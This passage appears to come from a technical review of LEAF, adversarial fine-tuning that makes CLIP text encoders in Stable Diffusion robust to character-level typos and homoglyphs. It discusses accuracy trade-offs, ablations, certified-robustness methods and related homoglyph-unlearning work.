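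|---|---|---|
| SD-1.5, MS-COCO | 54% | 18% |
| SD-1.5, Flickr30k | never | 47% |
| SDXL, MS-COCO | 9% | 4% |
| SDXL, Flickr30k | 7% | 2% |

These shares refer to worst-case edits. Random typos do much less harm, so LEAF has less to gain, and a larger share of prompts would need typos for its gains to outweigh its losses on clean prompts. For SD-1.5, the robust encoder is therefore hard to justify by its average score alone, unless people are deliberately attacking the system. The calculation also gives equal weight to a point gained by recovering a lost bear and a point lost to slightly worse detail, although most users would care more about the bear.

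### Why learning to ignore edits can do harm

A robust encoder is likely to perform somewhat worse on clean prompts, because it has to ignore a changed letter in "griezly" but not in "beer". An encoder that ignores too much will fail to tell apart texts with different meanings, a fault called excessive invariance. In other fields too, training for robustness often lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs, an effect known as the robustness-accuracy trade-off.

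The training objective can cause the encoder to merge words. If the search changes "a photo of a cat" into "a photo of a bat", the encoder learns to give the second text the original vector for the cat caption. But it also trains on captions about bats in which the search has changed some other word, and these teach it to keep the usual meaning of "bat", so the same word has two conflicting targets.

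With a squared distance as the loss, the best compromise between conflicting targets is their weighted average. As a simplified model, let $c$ and $b$ be the original vectors for the cat and bat captions, and let $w$ be the share of training in which each word stands for the other. The new vectors are

$$v_{\text{cat}}=(1-w)\,c+w\,b,\qquad v_{\text{bat}}=(1-w)\,b+w\,c,$$

and the distance between them is

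$$\lVert v_{\text{cat}}-v_{\text{bat}}\rVert=(1-2w)\,\lVert c-b\rVert .$$

With $w=0.1$, the two captions end up 20% closer together. With $w=0.5$, they have the same vector, so an image generator would receive no information about which animal the user wanted. In a real network, the vector for each text can't be set separately, so the effect will be less regular, but the captions will still be pulled closer together.

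The semantic constraint removes most of these conflicts. "Cat" can still become "?at", which may also be a damaged "hat" or "rat". Averaging those meanings does little harm because "?at" has no clear use as a word of its own.

### Comparing 24 ways of training the encoder

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested this by training the ViT-L/14 text encoder with every combination of six search strengths (the number of random trials $\rho$), edit budgets of one and two, and the semantic constraint on or off. They measured the damage to clean text with ImageNet, which has 1,000 picture categories. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with the text vector for every category name. All 24 text encoders were tested with the same image encoder (the robust FARE version) and correctly spelt category names, so a fall in accuracy means the text encoder has become worse at representing correct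 names.

Each table cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then accuracy on AG-News after a worst-case edit to each news text. The untrained text encoder scored 74.7 and 44.5.

| ρ | k = 1, no constraint | k = 2, no constraint | k = 1, constraint | k = 2, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.7 / 57.6 | 73.5 / 60.2 | 74.7 / 54.4 | 74.7 / 55.8 |
| 2 | 74.5 / 60.7 | 73.3 / 63.3 | 74.8 / 56.9 | 75.5 / 58.6 |
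| 5 | 72.0 / 62.9 | 67.4 / 65.4 | 74.8 / 58.6 | 75.2 / 59.9 |
| 10 | 70.1 / 64.8 | 60.4 / 67.0 | 74.8 / 59.9 | 74.1 / 61.5 |
| 20 | 67.5 / 65.2 | 55.3 / 66.7 | 73.6 / 60.7 | 73.0 / 62.8 |
| 50 | 65.5 / 66.3 | 53.3 / 67.8 | 72.6 / 63.2 | 70.5 / 63.5 |

With $k=1$ and $\rho=50$, the encoder loses 9.2 points on ImageNet without the constraint and 2.1 points with it. With two edits and no constraint, it loses 21.4 points. This is probably because a real word with a different meaning moves the vector a long way, so a strong search for the most damaging edit often finds one. Random edits ($\rho=1$) seldom do, since only a tiny fraction of all possible edits turn one word into another. With a single random edit, the encoder loses no points on ImageNet even without the constraint.

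Merging would also explain why the vectors of ten category names moved closer together as the training attacks became stronger. The shorter distances alone would not prove that the names became harder to distinguish, because distances also fall if all the vectors get shorter but keep their directions. But CLIP's classification ignores length, so the fall in ImageNet accuracy shows that the directions changed too.

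Accuracy on clean AG-News texts did not show this damage. It stayed between 77.4% and 79.1% in all 24 cases, compared with 78.7% before training. Clean accuracy on an easy task can miss a large loss. AG-News is easy because it has only four broad topics and each text has many words to go on, so an encoder can lose more than a quarter of its ImageNet accuracy without getting worse at sorting the news.

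### Most of the robustness comes cheaply

Random edits under the constraint raise adversarial accuracy from 44.5% to 54.4% with no loss on ImageNet. That 9.9-point gain is just over half of the 18.7 points gained with the final settings. Raising $\rho$ to 10 increases the gain to 15.4 points, or 82% of the total, still with no loss on ImageNet. Raising $\rho$ to 50 adds the remaining 3.3 points but loses 2.2 points on ImageNet.

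Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose $\rho=50$ for the encoders in their image experiments. For a generator that mostly receives clean prompts, $\rho=10$ might be better, because SD-1.5 could keep most of the protection and lose less than half a point. Trying it may need no new training, since their online collection is described as containing all the models trained for the paper. The outcome is uncertain because AG-News accuracy measures protection on news texts, not on images.

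The semantic constraint also looks less important in the table than the comparison at $\rho=50$ suggests. An encoder trained without it, with $k=2$ and $\rho=2$, scored 73.3 on ImageNet and 63.3 on attacked news texts, compared with 72.6 and 63.2 for the final settings. Differences this small may come from the training run rather than the settings (accuracy rose to 75.5 in one case, for no apparent reason), but the unconstrained encoder was at least as good on both measures. A weak search seems to avoid most real words by chance, even without the constraint.

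However, the AG-News test favours unconstrained training because its attacks can create real words. Changing "bear" to "beer" in a news story rarely changes the story's topic, so a classifier should ignore the change, but an image generator should draw the beer. Some of the robustness measured on AG-News would therefore be a fault in a text encoder for images, so a comparison of such encoders should use constrained attacks.

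### Larger encoders and image retrieval

The losses differ between CLIP sizes. Abad Rocamora and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy with each encoder replaced separately, which isolates the loss due to the text encoder. To measure retrieval of MS-COCO photographs, they replaced both encoders at once. The retrieval column gives the percentage of clean captions for which the correct photograph ranked first.

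| Model | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, robust text encoder | ImageNet, robust image encoder | Retrieval, original → both robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 76.4 | 73.4 | 74.7 | 49.11 → 48.71 |
| ViT-H/14 | 77.2 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 58.64 → 56.80 |
| ViT-g/14 | 77.8 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 60.64 → 55.98 |

The largest retrieval loss is 4.66 points, for ViT-g/14, but much of it may come from the image encoder. The robust image encoder lowers that model's ImageNet score by 4.0 points, and the robust text encoder lowers it by 1.5. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that the image encoder did worse because it was trained on batches of 64 images instead of 128. Neither SD-1.5 nor SDXL uses ViT-g/14, and there are no such results for ViT-bigG/14, the larger of SDXL's two encoders.

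The pattern is reversed for ViT-L/14, where the robust text encoder lowers the ImageNet score by 3.0 points but retrieval falls by only 0.40 points when both encoders are replaced. The strength of the search also has little effect on retrieval. The right photograph came first for 49.3% of clean captions with $\rho=1$, 49.6% with $\rho=5$ and 48.7% with $\rho=50$.

A plausible explanation is that an MS-COCO caption contains several informative words, so a slightly imprecise vector for one of them matters little. An ImageNet category name has only a word or two, and CLIP must distinguish many similar categories, such as breeds of dog. If this is right, the clean CLIPScores underestimate how much the robust encoder reduces image quality for short, specific prompts. "A photo of a whippet" might suffer more than "A woman posing for the camera standing on skis". An easy test would be to generate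 images from bare ImageNet category names with both encoders and classify the results.

The size of the shift in clean vectors does not predict the damage to classification. Training moved the clean vectors of ViT-H/14 farther than those of ViT-L/14 (a squared distance of 13.3, compared with 6.8), but ViT-H/14 lost only 0.2 points on ImageNet. Longer vectors can move farther without changing direction as much, and a shift shared by all texts harms classification less than one that brings their vectors closer together. A shared shift could still matter to an image generator, which was trained on vectors in their original positions.

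One more experiment uses no image encoder, so changes to an image encoder can't explain its results. It uses CLIP's text encoder to classify a text by comparing it with a sentence for each label, such as "Positive Review" or "Negative Review". On clean texts, the robust encoder scored lower than the original on all four datasets, losing 1.3 points on AG-News, 1.4 on SST-2 (sentences from film reviews), 2.5 on IMDB (full film reviews) and 3.2 on Yelp (reviews of businesses). But the original encoder scored only 54% to 60%, and guessing would give 50% on the three sets of reviews, so these results are weak evidence of how the encoders handle the kind of description that people give to an image generator.

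### Image quality that CLIPScore would miss

Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not compute FID or ask people which images they preferred. This matters because CLIPScore is hardly sensitive to an image's visual quality. A retrained encoder could make skin look waxy or backgrounds repetitive without changing the text-to-image score. The score comparing generated images with the original photographs is slightly more sensitive to appearance, and it is reassuring that it fell only a little. But the photographs differ from the generated images in so many other ways that a modest fall in quality could go unnoticed.

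In a simple preference test, people would see two images generated from the same clean caption and seed, one with each encoder, and choose the better one without knowing which encoder was used for each. About 800 independent choices would usually be enough to detect a preference of 55 to 45. Ruling out a slighter preference would take several times as many choices, but a slighter preference would also matter less to users.

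### Counting objects and assigning colours

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also did not test whether the images contain the right number of objects or give each object the right colour. Matching colours to objects, known as attribute binding, depends on word order, since "a red cup and a blue plate" and "a blue cup and a red plate" contain the same words. CLIP's pooled embedding records word order poorly, and LEAF trains the encoder to reproduce that embedding. If the token states hold more information about which colour belongs to which object, training could damage that information with little effect on the loss.

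The experiment that reconstructed captions from their pooled embeddings gives some indirect evidence about word order. BLEU, a measure that rewards words in the right order, rose from 8.3 with the original ViT-L/14 encoder to 12.2 with the robust one, so the pooled embedding hasn't obviously lost information about order. But both scores are very low, and BLEU also rises when a reconstruction contains more of the right words. The experiment also can't show what happened to the token states, because it reconstructed captions from pooled embeddings.

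Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque provide a benchmark that could fill this gap. It has 1,140 prompts, with separate rules for attributes such as number (2,228 rules), colour (1,660), size and position. It also includes versions of the tests with typos and synonyms, so it could measure how much a robust encoder worsens results on clean prompts and improves them on perturbed ones.

The choice of prompts would matter, because SDXL does badly on the hardest ones even with its original encoders. On prompts that combined every kind of rule, it got the number right for 17% of objects and the colour right for 16%, which leaves little room for a worse encoder to lower the scores. Over all combinations of rules, SDXL scored 27% for number and 52% for colour, so a fall would be easier to see. Reliably detecting a fall of five percentage points in colour would take roughly 1,600 judgments per encoder,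 if each judgment were independent.

Prompts with more requirements would test counting and colour better than longer prompts would. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque compared the effects of prompt length and "compositional load", the number of objects plus the number of requirements placed on them. In a regression that included both, an increase of one standard deviation in load was associated with a drop of 0.36 standard deviations in counting accuracy, while the same increase in length was associated with almost no change (+0.02). For colour accuracy, the figures were −0.13 for load and −0.01 for length. The longer captions in Flickr30k are therefore not necessarily a harder test of these abilities than those in MS-COCO.

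### Rare names

Excessive invariance is likely to persist for names despite the semantic constraint, because a dictionary can't list every name. For example, if the search changes "surf" to "smurf", the encoder learns to treat a "smurf board" as a surfboard, and someone who wants a Smurf may get a surfer. The image experiments wouldn't reveal this, because MS-COCO and Flickr30k captions describe anonymous people and common objects.

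Two names can also differ by one letter, as those of the painters Monet and Manet do. If the word list contains neither, the rule as described allows the search to turn one into the other. The stricter word count that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print rejects this edit, because the number of English words stays the same. The stricter count therefore blocks most direct edits to unlisted names, but the search can still misspell an ordinary word as an unlisted name.

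A suitable test would pair each rare name with the common word or other name closest to it in spelling, and check whether the robust encoder makes their images more alike. Users of image generators often name an artist or a character in their prompts, so testing only on the standard captions would understate how much this matters.

### Misspellings that the user wants

Sometimes the exact spelling is part of the request, as in a sign that reads "Ye Olde Shoppe", and a perfectly robust encoder would discard it. LEAF is far from perfectly robust. A worst-case edit still moves its pooled embedding about two-thirds as far as it moves the original encoder's, so some of the difference in spelling must reach the generator.

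SDXL has little ability to render text in images, so it has little to lose. Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque measured this ability by the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number requested, so perfect text scores 0. On prompts that combined every kind of rule, SDXL scored 5.55, or more than five errors for every word requested. Gemini 3.1 Flash scored 0.29 and Z-Image Turbo 0.49.

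A robust encoder would therefore harm results on clean prompts mainly in newer generators that can render text correctly. These generators already have trouble with deliberate misspellings, often replacing the requested error with a different one, and an encoder trained to ignore spelling could make that worse. Tests on SD-1.5 or SDXL can't show the size of the effect, because both models get the text on signs mostly wrong with any encoder. One precaution would be to use the robust encoder only for the description and encode quoted text separately, but SD-1.5 and SDXL have no separate input for quoted text.

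### Add-ons made for the original encoder

Many people use Stable Diffusion with small add-on files that teach it a new style, person or object. Existing add-ons should load with the robust encoder, since it has the same structure as the original. But the LEAF experiments did not address whether they still give the same results.

The risk depends on what the add-on changes. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) file adds small corrections to a network's existing weights. If it corrects only the UNet, it should work about as well as the UNet does with the new encoder. Some LoRA files also correct the text encoder, but those corrections were trained for the original encoder's weights, which differ from the new encoder's.

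Textual inversion is probably more sensitive to a change of encoder. It represents a new object or style by one or a few invented tokens, whose input vectors are adjusted until the generator produces the right images. These vectors are tuned to the exact weights of the original encoder and needn't resemble the vector of any real word. LEAF trains only on ordinary captions and their misspellings, so it does not specifically preserve the encoder's response to such vectors. Anyone who relies on them would have to compare images from both encoders before switching, and might need to retrain the vectors.

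## Does the robustness extend to changes it was not trained on?

The LEAF encoder was trained on captions with one changed character, but it also outperforms the original encoder when several characters change or when a text contains ordinary typing errors. Rewording a text still changes its results a great deal. Most of this evidence comes from text classification and image retrieval, where experiments require much less computation than in image generation.

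### More edits and other kinds of text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested the ViT-L/14 encoder on AG-News with edit budgets from one to five. With the original text encoder, accuracy was close to zero from four edits onwards. This is below the 25% expected from guessing among four topics because the search picks edits that produce a wrong answer. LEAF had the highest accuracy at every budget. The results are shown only as curves, so the exact gain at each budget is not known.

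They also attacked three collections of reviews that CLIP had to label as positive or negative. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for ViT-L/14, before and after the worst single edit that Charmer-20 found. Both encoders in the robust model were retrained.

| Texts | Original, clean → attacked | Robust, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 71.2 → 6.8 | 71.9 → 23.2 |
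| IMDB (full film reviews) | 61.6 → 13.7 | 61.4 → 31.0 |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 80.9 → 21.0 | 82.0 → 43.8 |

After one edit, the original model kept its label for about one in ten of the SST-2 sentences it had labelled correctly, and the robust model for about one in three. The protection therefore extends to texts quite unlike the web captions used in training, but one edit still changes the robust model's label for most of these sentences. The attacks had no semantic constraint, so they included edits that were excluded from training, such as turning one English word into another.

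In the test that uses only the text encoder, LEAF raised accuracy under attack from 3.2% to 24.1% on SST-2 and from 24.9% to 44.9% on IMDB, so the retrained image encoder doesn't explain the gain.

### Does the search miss worse edits?

A search that misses harmful edits can make an encoder look safer than it is. LEAF also lowered the worst-case loss in a complete search of single edits to 100 AG-News texts. However, this loss measures how far the embedding moves, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not report how many texts were assigned the wrong topic.

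*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) provides further evidence by comparing Charmer with a search of every possible single edit, on small classifiers that read text one character at a time. The most accurate AG-News classifiers still assigned the right topic to 62.20% of texts after the worst edit Charmer found, and to 62.07% after the worst edit the full search found. The gap never exceeded 0.2 percentage points across four datasets and three versions of the classifier.

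If Charmer works as well on CLIP, the published accuracies for single edits are close to the true worst case. Larger budgets have no such check because the complete search took too long at distance 2. In these experiments, an AG-News text had up to 85,686 variants even at distance 1.

### Edits that aim for a particular wrong answer

LEAF trains on edits that move a caption's embedding away from its original position, in any direction. An attacker may instead want to move the embedding toward a specific target. For example, CLIP models are used to filter datasets and detect sexual content, and an attacker could try to edit a forbidden text so that its embedding resembles that of a harmless one.

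Abad Rocamora and colleagues used such targeted edits in their MS-COCO retrieval test, under the semantic constraint. They ran the search with three unrelated target sentences: one about a man kicking a stray dog, one about a pyramid and one about teenagers vandalising a statue. The table shows recall at 1 (the percentage of captions for which the right photograph still ranked first), averaged over the three targets.

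| Model | Original, 1 edit | Robust, 1 edit | Original, 2 edits | Robust, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 37.31 | 45.06 | 30.66 | 40.22 |
| ViT-H/14 | 47.81 | 52.97 | 39.26 | 49.31 |
| ViT-g/14 | 47.93 | 52.30 | 37.51 | 48.71 |

At two edits, the robust models gain between 9.6 and 11.2 points, so the protection extends to an attack goal that was not used in training. These figures may not be the worst case for retrieval, though, because a search designed only to lower the right photograph's rank might do more damage than one that also has to approach a pyramid.

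Training on random edits ($\rho=1$) provides a large part of this protection, about 60% of the gain for ViT-L/14 at two edits. With $\rho=1$, the model averaged 36.3% over the three targets, compared with 30.5% for the original model and 40.2% for the final settings ($\rho=50$) in the same detailed results. The ranking of the stronger settings depends on the target. Against the sentence about the statue, $\rho=10$ did better than $\rho=50$ (41.4% against 38.6%).

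### An independent test with everyday changes

All of these tests used a search program, but Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, tested changes that people plausibly make when they search for videos. They object that the symbols and digits in LEAF's training attacks are unlike real queries, so their study is a useful check on whether the training helps ordinary users.

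They took 190 English queries from TRECVID, a long-running evaluation of video search, and ranked about a million keyframes (still pictures that each represent one video shot) by their similarity to each query. They then altered the query and ranked the keyframes again with the same model. Their changes fall into three classes:

- surface: case, punctuation, and added, missing, swapped or mistyped letters
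- syntactic: reducing the query to its keywords or nouns, sometimes in shuffled order
- semantic: synonyms and paraphrases

One of their seven models, which they call FARE2-H14, is the LEAF version of ViT-H/14. Its full name includes the settings of the final LEAF encoders ("rho50", "k1" and "constrained") and follows the naming pattern of the models Abad Rocamora and colleagues released. Another of the seven, LAION-H14, is the original model from which LEAF's training started. The "FARE2" in the first model's name suggests that its image encoder was also retrained, and this may account for some of the difference between the two models.

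### How the study measures a change in ranking

Tran and Rossetto compare two rankings with rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives more weight to the top of the list. Let $A_d$ and $B_d$ be the first $d$ results before and after the change. The standard definition is

$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d\ge 1}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d\cap B_d|}{d},\qquad \text{instability}=1-\text{RBO}.$$

They set $p=0.99$, which gives the first ten results about 27% of the weight and the first hundred about 85%. Their printed formula divides by the depth twice. This must be a misprint, because two identical rankings would then score only about 0.05, and instability could never be lower than 0.95.

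The regression gives a baseline instability of 0.568. Instability is $1-\text{RBO}$, so this corresponds to an RBO of 0.432, which two rankings would have if they shared about 43% of their results at every depth. A typical change therefore replaces more than half of the results.

A second measure, the brittleness index, relates the change in ranking to how far the query's embedding moved:

$$\text{brittleness}=\log\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the original and the altered query}}.$$

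Suppose the average distance between queries is 0.6. If adding a full stop moves the embedding by 0.02 and causes an instability of 0.2, the brittleness is $\ln(0.2\times0.6/0.02)=\ln 6\approx1.8$. If a paraphrase moves the embedding by 0.3 and causes an instability of 0.7, the brittleness is $\ln 1.4\approx0.3$. The paraphrase changes the ranking far more, but the full stop changes it more relative to how far the embedding moves.

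### Steady on typos, unsteady on rewording

Surface changes affected the rankings least, but adding a full stop to the end of a query still altered the results, which it should never do. FARE2-H14 and EVA02-L14, whose text encoder is a large language model, kept the most results under these changes. Tran and Rossetto report the results by class in charts and words, so how much steadier the LEAF model was than LAION-H14 on typos alone can't be calculated.

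For most of the models, robustness to changes of case doesn't come from training. They convert capitals to lower case before encoding the text, so a change of case cannot affect them. LEAF is one of these models because it keeps CLIP's original tokeniser. The results for punctuation and typos are more informative, particularly because the typos include missing letters, which the printed version of LEAF's training algorithm doesn't produce.

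Syntactic changes had a considerably larger effect. Dropping words did more damage than shuffling them, which fits other evidence that CLIP is not very sensitive to word order. Some of this instability is reasonable, because a query reduced to its nouns no longer contains the action, and a good search engine should then return different pictures.

Synonyms and paraphrases left very little overlap between the rankings, though EVA02-L14 tolerated them somewhat better than the other models. Across all changes, FARE2-H14 was significantly more stable than average, but Tran and Rossetto conclude that neither EVA02-L14 nor FARE2-H14 eliminated the sensitivity to rewording or syntactic changes. LEAF's training gives no reason to expect otherwise, since it never pairs a caption with a paraphrase.

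FARE2-H14 and EVA02-L14 also had the lowest brittleness. For LEAF, this is evidence that training did not merely move all embeddings closer together. That would shrink the distance between different queries as much as the distance between a query and its misspelt version, so the brittleness index would stay the same.

Neither measure shows whether the results are correct. An encoder that gave every query the same embedding would return the same ranking every time, so its instability would be zero. The MS-COCO retrieval test avoids this problem because it counts how often the correct photograph ranks first.

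### From search results to generated images

A search engine ranks a million keyframes by their similarity to a single pooled embedding, and many of them are almost equally similar. A small shift in that embedding can therefore reorder the results without changing their subject. If a paraphrased query returns a hundred pictures of bears that the original query didn't return, instability is high even though every picture shows a bear. The high instability under rewording doesn't mean that a generator would draw the wrong subject equally often.

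A stable ranking doesn't guarantee a stable image either, because the UNet is conditioned mainly on the token states, which retrieval doesn't use. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (2026) found that transformer-based image generators could follow prompts and maintain image quality when given only a separate vector for each word, labelled with the word's position. The generators relied mainly on the meanings and order of individual words, and did most of the linguistic decoding themselves. For such a generator, the vector for "griezly" may matter more than the embedding of the whole prompt. SD-1.5 and SDXL use a UNet, so the finding may not fully apply to them.

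Retrieval is therefore best used for quick comparisons between encoders. An encoder that fails to match "griezly" with "grizzly" in retrieval is a poor candidate for a generator, but one that succeeds still needs testing on generated images.

### Changes that remain untested

Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out attacks that replace whole words because these often change the meaning. That is a good reason to exclude them from automatic training, but users also reword prompts. The results for synonyms in video search suggest that LEAF gives little protection against such changes. A fair test on images would need people to confirm that each substitution preserves the meaning.

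Abad Rocamora and colleagues did not test LEAF against a search through the whole image model, like that of Gao and colleagues, which scores edits by the images they produce. The main obstacle is computing time. Charmer-20 needs 2,025 evaluations for one edit to the bear caption, so at two seconds per image, the search would take over an hour for a single seed. A faster version could use the encoder to select the 20 most promising edits and generate images only for those.

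Zhuang and colleagues added five-character strings to the end of prompts, while LEAF's image tests changed at most four characters. The added strings also affect the filler positions at the end of the prompt, which LEAF's training protects least.

**Other languages and scripts.** The image tests use English captions, and the semantic constraint relies on an English dictionary. In German, changing one letter turns "Katze" (cat) into "Tatze" (paw), and the constraint would not detect the new word because it isn't in an English dictionary. In Chinese, replacing one character can turn "cat" into "dog", so even an edit budget of one allows a complete change of subject. Letters from other alphabets are another gap. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a" but is a different character to the tokeniser, and none of the perturbed captions that Abad Rocamora and colleagues print contains such a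 letter.

They also list attacks that alter a text and an image together as an open question. Such attacks matter more for filters and search engines than for text-to-image generation, where the user supplies no image.

### Can anyone prove that an encoder is robust?

An attack that fails shows only that this particular search found nothing. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no edit within the budget can change the result. The method closest to LEAF is LipsLev, which Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher developed for text classifiers. It calculates an upper limit $G$ on how much one character edit can change the classifier's margin $g$, the lead of the chosen label over another label. If $S'$ is a text at distance $d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S')$ from $S$, then

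$$|g(S)-g(S')|\le G\cdot d_{\text{Lev}}(S,S').$$

With a margin of 2.4 and $G=1$, two edits can lower the margin to 0.4 at worst, so the label cannot change, but three edits might change it. In general, the certificate covers $\lfloor g(S)/G\rfloor$ edits, where the rival label is the one that gives the smallest number.

The limit $G$ is a product with one factor for each layer. The first layer turns characters into vectors. Inserting or deleting a character changes the sequence of vectors by at most the length of that character's vector, and replacing a character changes it by at most the distance between the two characters' vectors. Each later layer multiplies the change by at most a factor that depends on the layer's weights. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by its factor, which keeps $G$ at 1 or below.

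The table gives the percentage of AG-News texts that the classifier labels correctly, for the version with the best results.

| Edits | Withstand Charmer | Withstand every edit | Proven safe by LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.20 | 62.07 | 38.80 |
| 2 | 46.47 | not computed | 13.93 |

LipsLev takes about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 for the complete search, but it fails to prove the safety of many texts that are in fact safe. Training the classifier for these proofs also lowers its accuracy on clean text. On SST-2, the same design scored 87.2% with ordinary training and 66.6% with LipsLev's, while always giving the same answer would score 55.7%.

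Short texts are harder to certify. The AG-News texts that LipsLev proved safe at one edit averaged 259 characters, and the others averaged 228. The bear caption has 62, so typical image prompts would be hard to certify.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give three reasons why LipsLev doesn't work on CLIP: it cannot limit what a tokeniser does when one character changes, transformers without a tokeniser do poorly on character-level tasks, and a standard transformer has no finite $G$ that holds for all inputs. Reviews from 2026 indicate little change. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* describes LipsLev as a method for convolutional classifiers, the simpler kind of network it was built for, and *Lipschitz Thinking* calls it a first step.

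*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) gives a limit for a one-layer transformer. This is closer to CLIP's design, but CLIP's text encoder in SD-1.5 has 12 layers. The limit also counts edits to tokens, so a single typing error such as "stan3s" counts as three edits.

Another approach, randomised deletion, works with any classifier. *RS-Del* (2023) deletes random parts of a text many times, classifies every shortened copy and takes a vote. An edit can't affect a copy from which the edited part has been deleted. If the correct label wins a share $\mu$ of the votes and each part is deleted with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, its share after $r$ edits is at least

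$$\mu-1+p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}.$$

The certificate holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty, because the program estimates $\mu$ from a sample.

This formula shows why the method is poorly suited to image prompts. Suppose that a label needs half the votes to win. Even if every copy of the clean prompt gets the right label ($\mu=1$), a guarantee against one edit requires $p_{\text{del}}\ge 0.5$, and a guarantee against two requires $p_{\text{del}}\ge 0.71$. Deleting characters from the bear caption at these rates would leave about 31 of its 62 characters in the first case and 18 in the second. "Grizzly bear" might become "gizyba", and no encoder is likely to recover the animal from that.

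Later work refines these certificates. *AdaptDel* (2025) makes the deletion rate adaptable. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) derives an approximate certificate that takes less computation, and notes that replacements are the worst case for a fixed number of edits. Both still certify a classifier's label, which an image generator doesn't have. A guarantee against topic drift would therefore also have to limit how the UNet responds to every permitted change in the token states, across all denoising steps.

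## What have other ways of retraining the text encoder achieved?

Other projects have retrained CLIP's text encoder to ignore look-alike letters from other scripts, to ignore unsafe wording, or to keep a removed concept from coming back. Each largely succeeded with the changes it targeted but made clean images somewhat worse. The FID rose by 1% when the encoder was trained to ignore five characters, and by 16% when it was trained to forget nudity and resist attempts to bring it back. None of this training used ordinary misspellings, so it is mainly useful here as evidence on how to protect results on clean prompts while changing an encoder. All the image quality figures come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which are much older than the generators of 2026.

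### Letters that only look Latin

A homoglyph is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another. Unicode, the standard that numbers the characters of the world's scripts, has separate numbers for the Latin "A", the Greek "Α" and the Cyrillic "А", although most fonts draw them identically. The tokeniser works from these numbers.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis*, found that replacing one letter with a look-alike from another script can pull a picture towards that script's culture. They gave OpenAI's generator DALL-E 2 the prompt "A city in bright sunshine" and got cities in various styles. When they replaced the article "A", which adds almost nothing to the prompt's meaning, with its Greek look-alike, the cities had traditional Greek architecture, and two of them looked like Athens. Replacing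 the "o" of "of" in "A photo of an actress" also changed faces, clothing and jewellery.

Those pictures still showed their intended subjects, a city and an actress. A homoglyph in the subject's name can remove the subject from the picture. When the prompt "Big Ben in the rain" contained a Cyrillic "В", DALL-E 2 drew rainy places without the clock tower. Struppek and colleagues report that they could hide any object this way, though names of several words, such as New York, needed a homoglyph in each word.

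They traced the cultural effect to the text encoder by subtracting the embedding of a Latin letter from that of a Korean or Arabic one and adding the difference to the embedding of an ordinary English prompt in Stable Diffusion. The images shifted towards the corresponding culture even though the prompt contained only Latin letters. CLIP presumably learned the association from web captions, where Greek letters tend to accompany pictures of Greek things.

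The effect was weaker for most scripts in Stable Diffusion 2.1, which has a different text encoder. It was nearly absent for the Cyrillic character but apparently stronger for the Korean one. Long prompts with many explicit details could also mask the effect.

### Homoglyph unlearning

The remedy that Struppek and colleagues proposed came three years before LEAF and has much the same structure. It starts with two copies of the encoder, freezes one as a teacher and trains the other. Write $f_0$ for the frozen copy, $f_\theta$ for the one in training, $H$ for the list of homoglyphs, and $z\oplus h$ for a prompt $z$ in which homoglyph $h$ has replaced one Latin letter. $B$ and $B_h$ are batches of English prompts. Training minimises

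$$-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{z\in B}\text{sim}\bigl(f_0(z),f_\theta(z)\bigr)\;-\;\sum_{h\in H}\frac{1}{|B_h|}\sum_{z\in B_h}\text{sim}\bigl(f_0(z),f_\theta(z\oplus h)\bigr).$$

The first term keeps the embedding of a clean prompt where it was. The second moves the embedding of a prompt with a Greek "ο" to where the original encoder puts the same prompt with a Latin "o". LEAF uses the same kind of target but has no separate term for clean prompts.

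The list contained five characters that resemble the letter "o", from the Greek, Cyrillic, Arabic, Korean and African scripts. Each training step used 128 clean prompts and 128 altered prompts for each homoglyph, so the clean term made up one-sixth of the total. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned web images. Training ended after 500 steps and 320,000 altered prompts, compared with 2.4 million altered prompts for LEAF.

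This loss uses cosine similarity, so it doesn't control the length of the embeddings, but the image results suggest that their length didn't change in a harmful way. The formula also doesn't specify whether "embedding" means the pooled embedding or the token states. The loss may cover the token states too, because the subtraction experiment must have changed them: they are the only text encoder output that Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses.

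To measure the cultural effect before and after, Struppek and colleagues wrote 30 prompts with a gap, such as "A small # town": ten about people, ten about buildings and ten about other subjects, such as food and clothing. They generated ten images with the gap closed and ten with a homoglyph in it, using the same seeds. A separate CLIP model then compared every image with a prompt that names the culture, in this case "A small Greek town". If $x_i$ is the image from the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}_i$ the one from the prompt with the homoglyph, and $z_i$ the prompt that names the culture, then

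$$\text{Relative Bias}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\text{sim}(\tilde{x}_i,z_i)-\text{sim}(x_i,z_i)}{\text{sim}(x_i,z_i)}.$$

A value of 50% means that the homoglyph made the images 50% more similar to the prompt that names the culture. In SD-1.5 with the original encoder, the Greek character mainly affected buildings, the Korean and African characters affected people most, and the Arabic character affected all three groups of prompts. The Cyrillic character had a weaker but noticeable effect. Retraining removed nearly all of the bias, though a little remained in a few cases, such as the African character. These results appear only in a bar chart, so the exact reduction is unknown.

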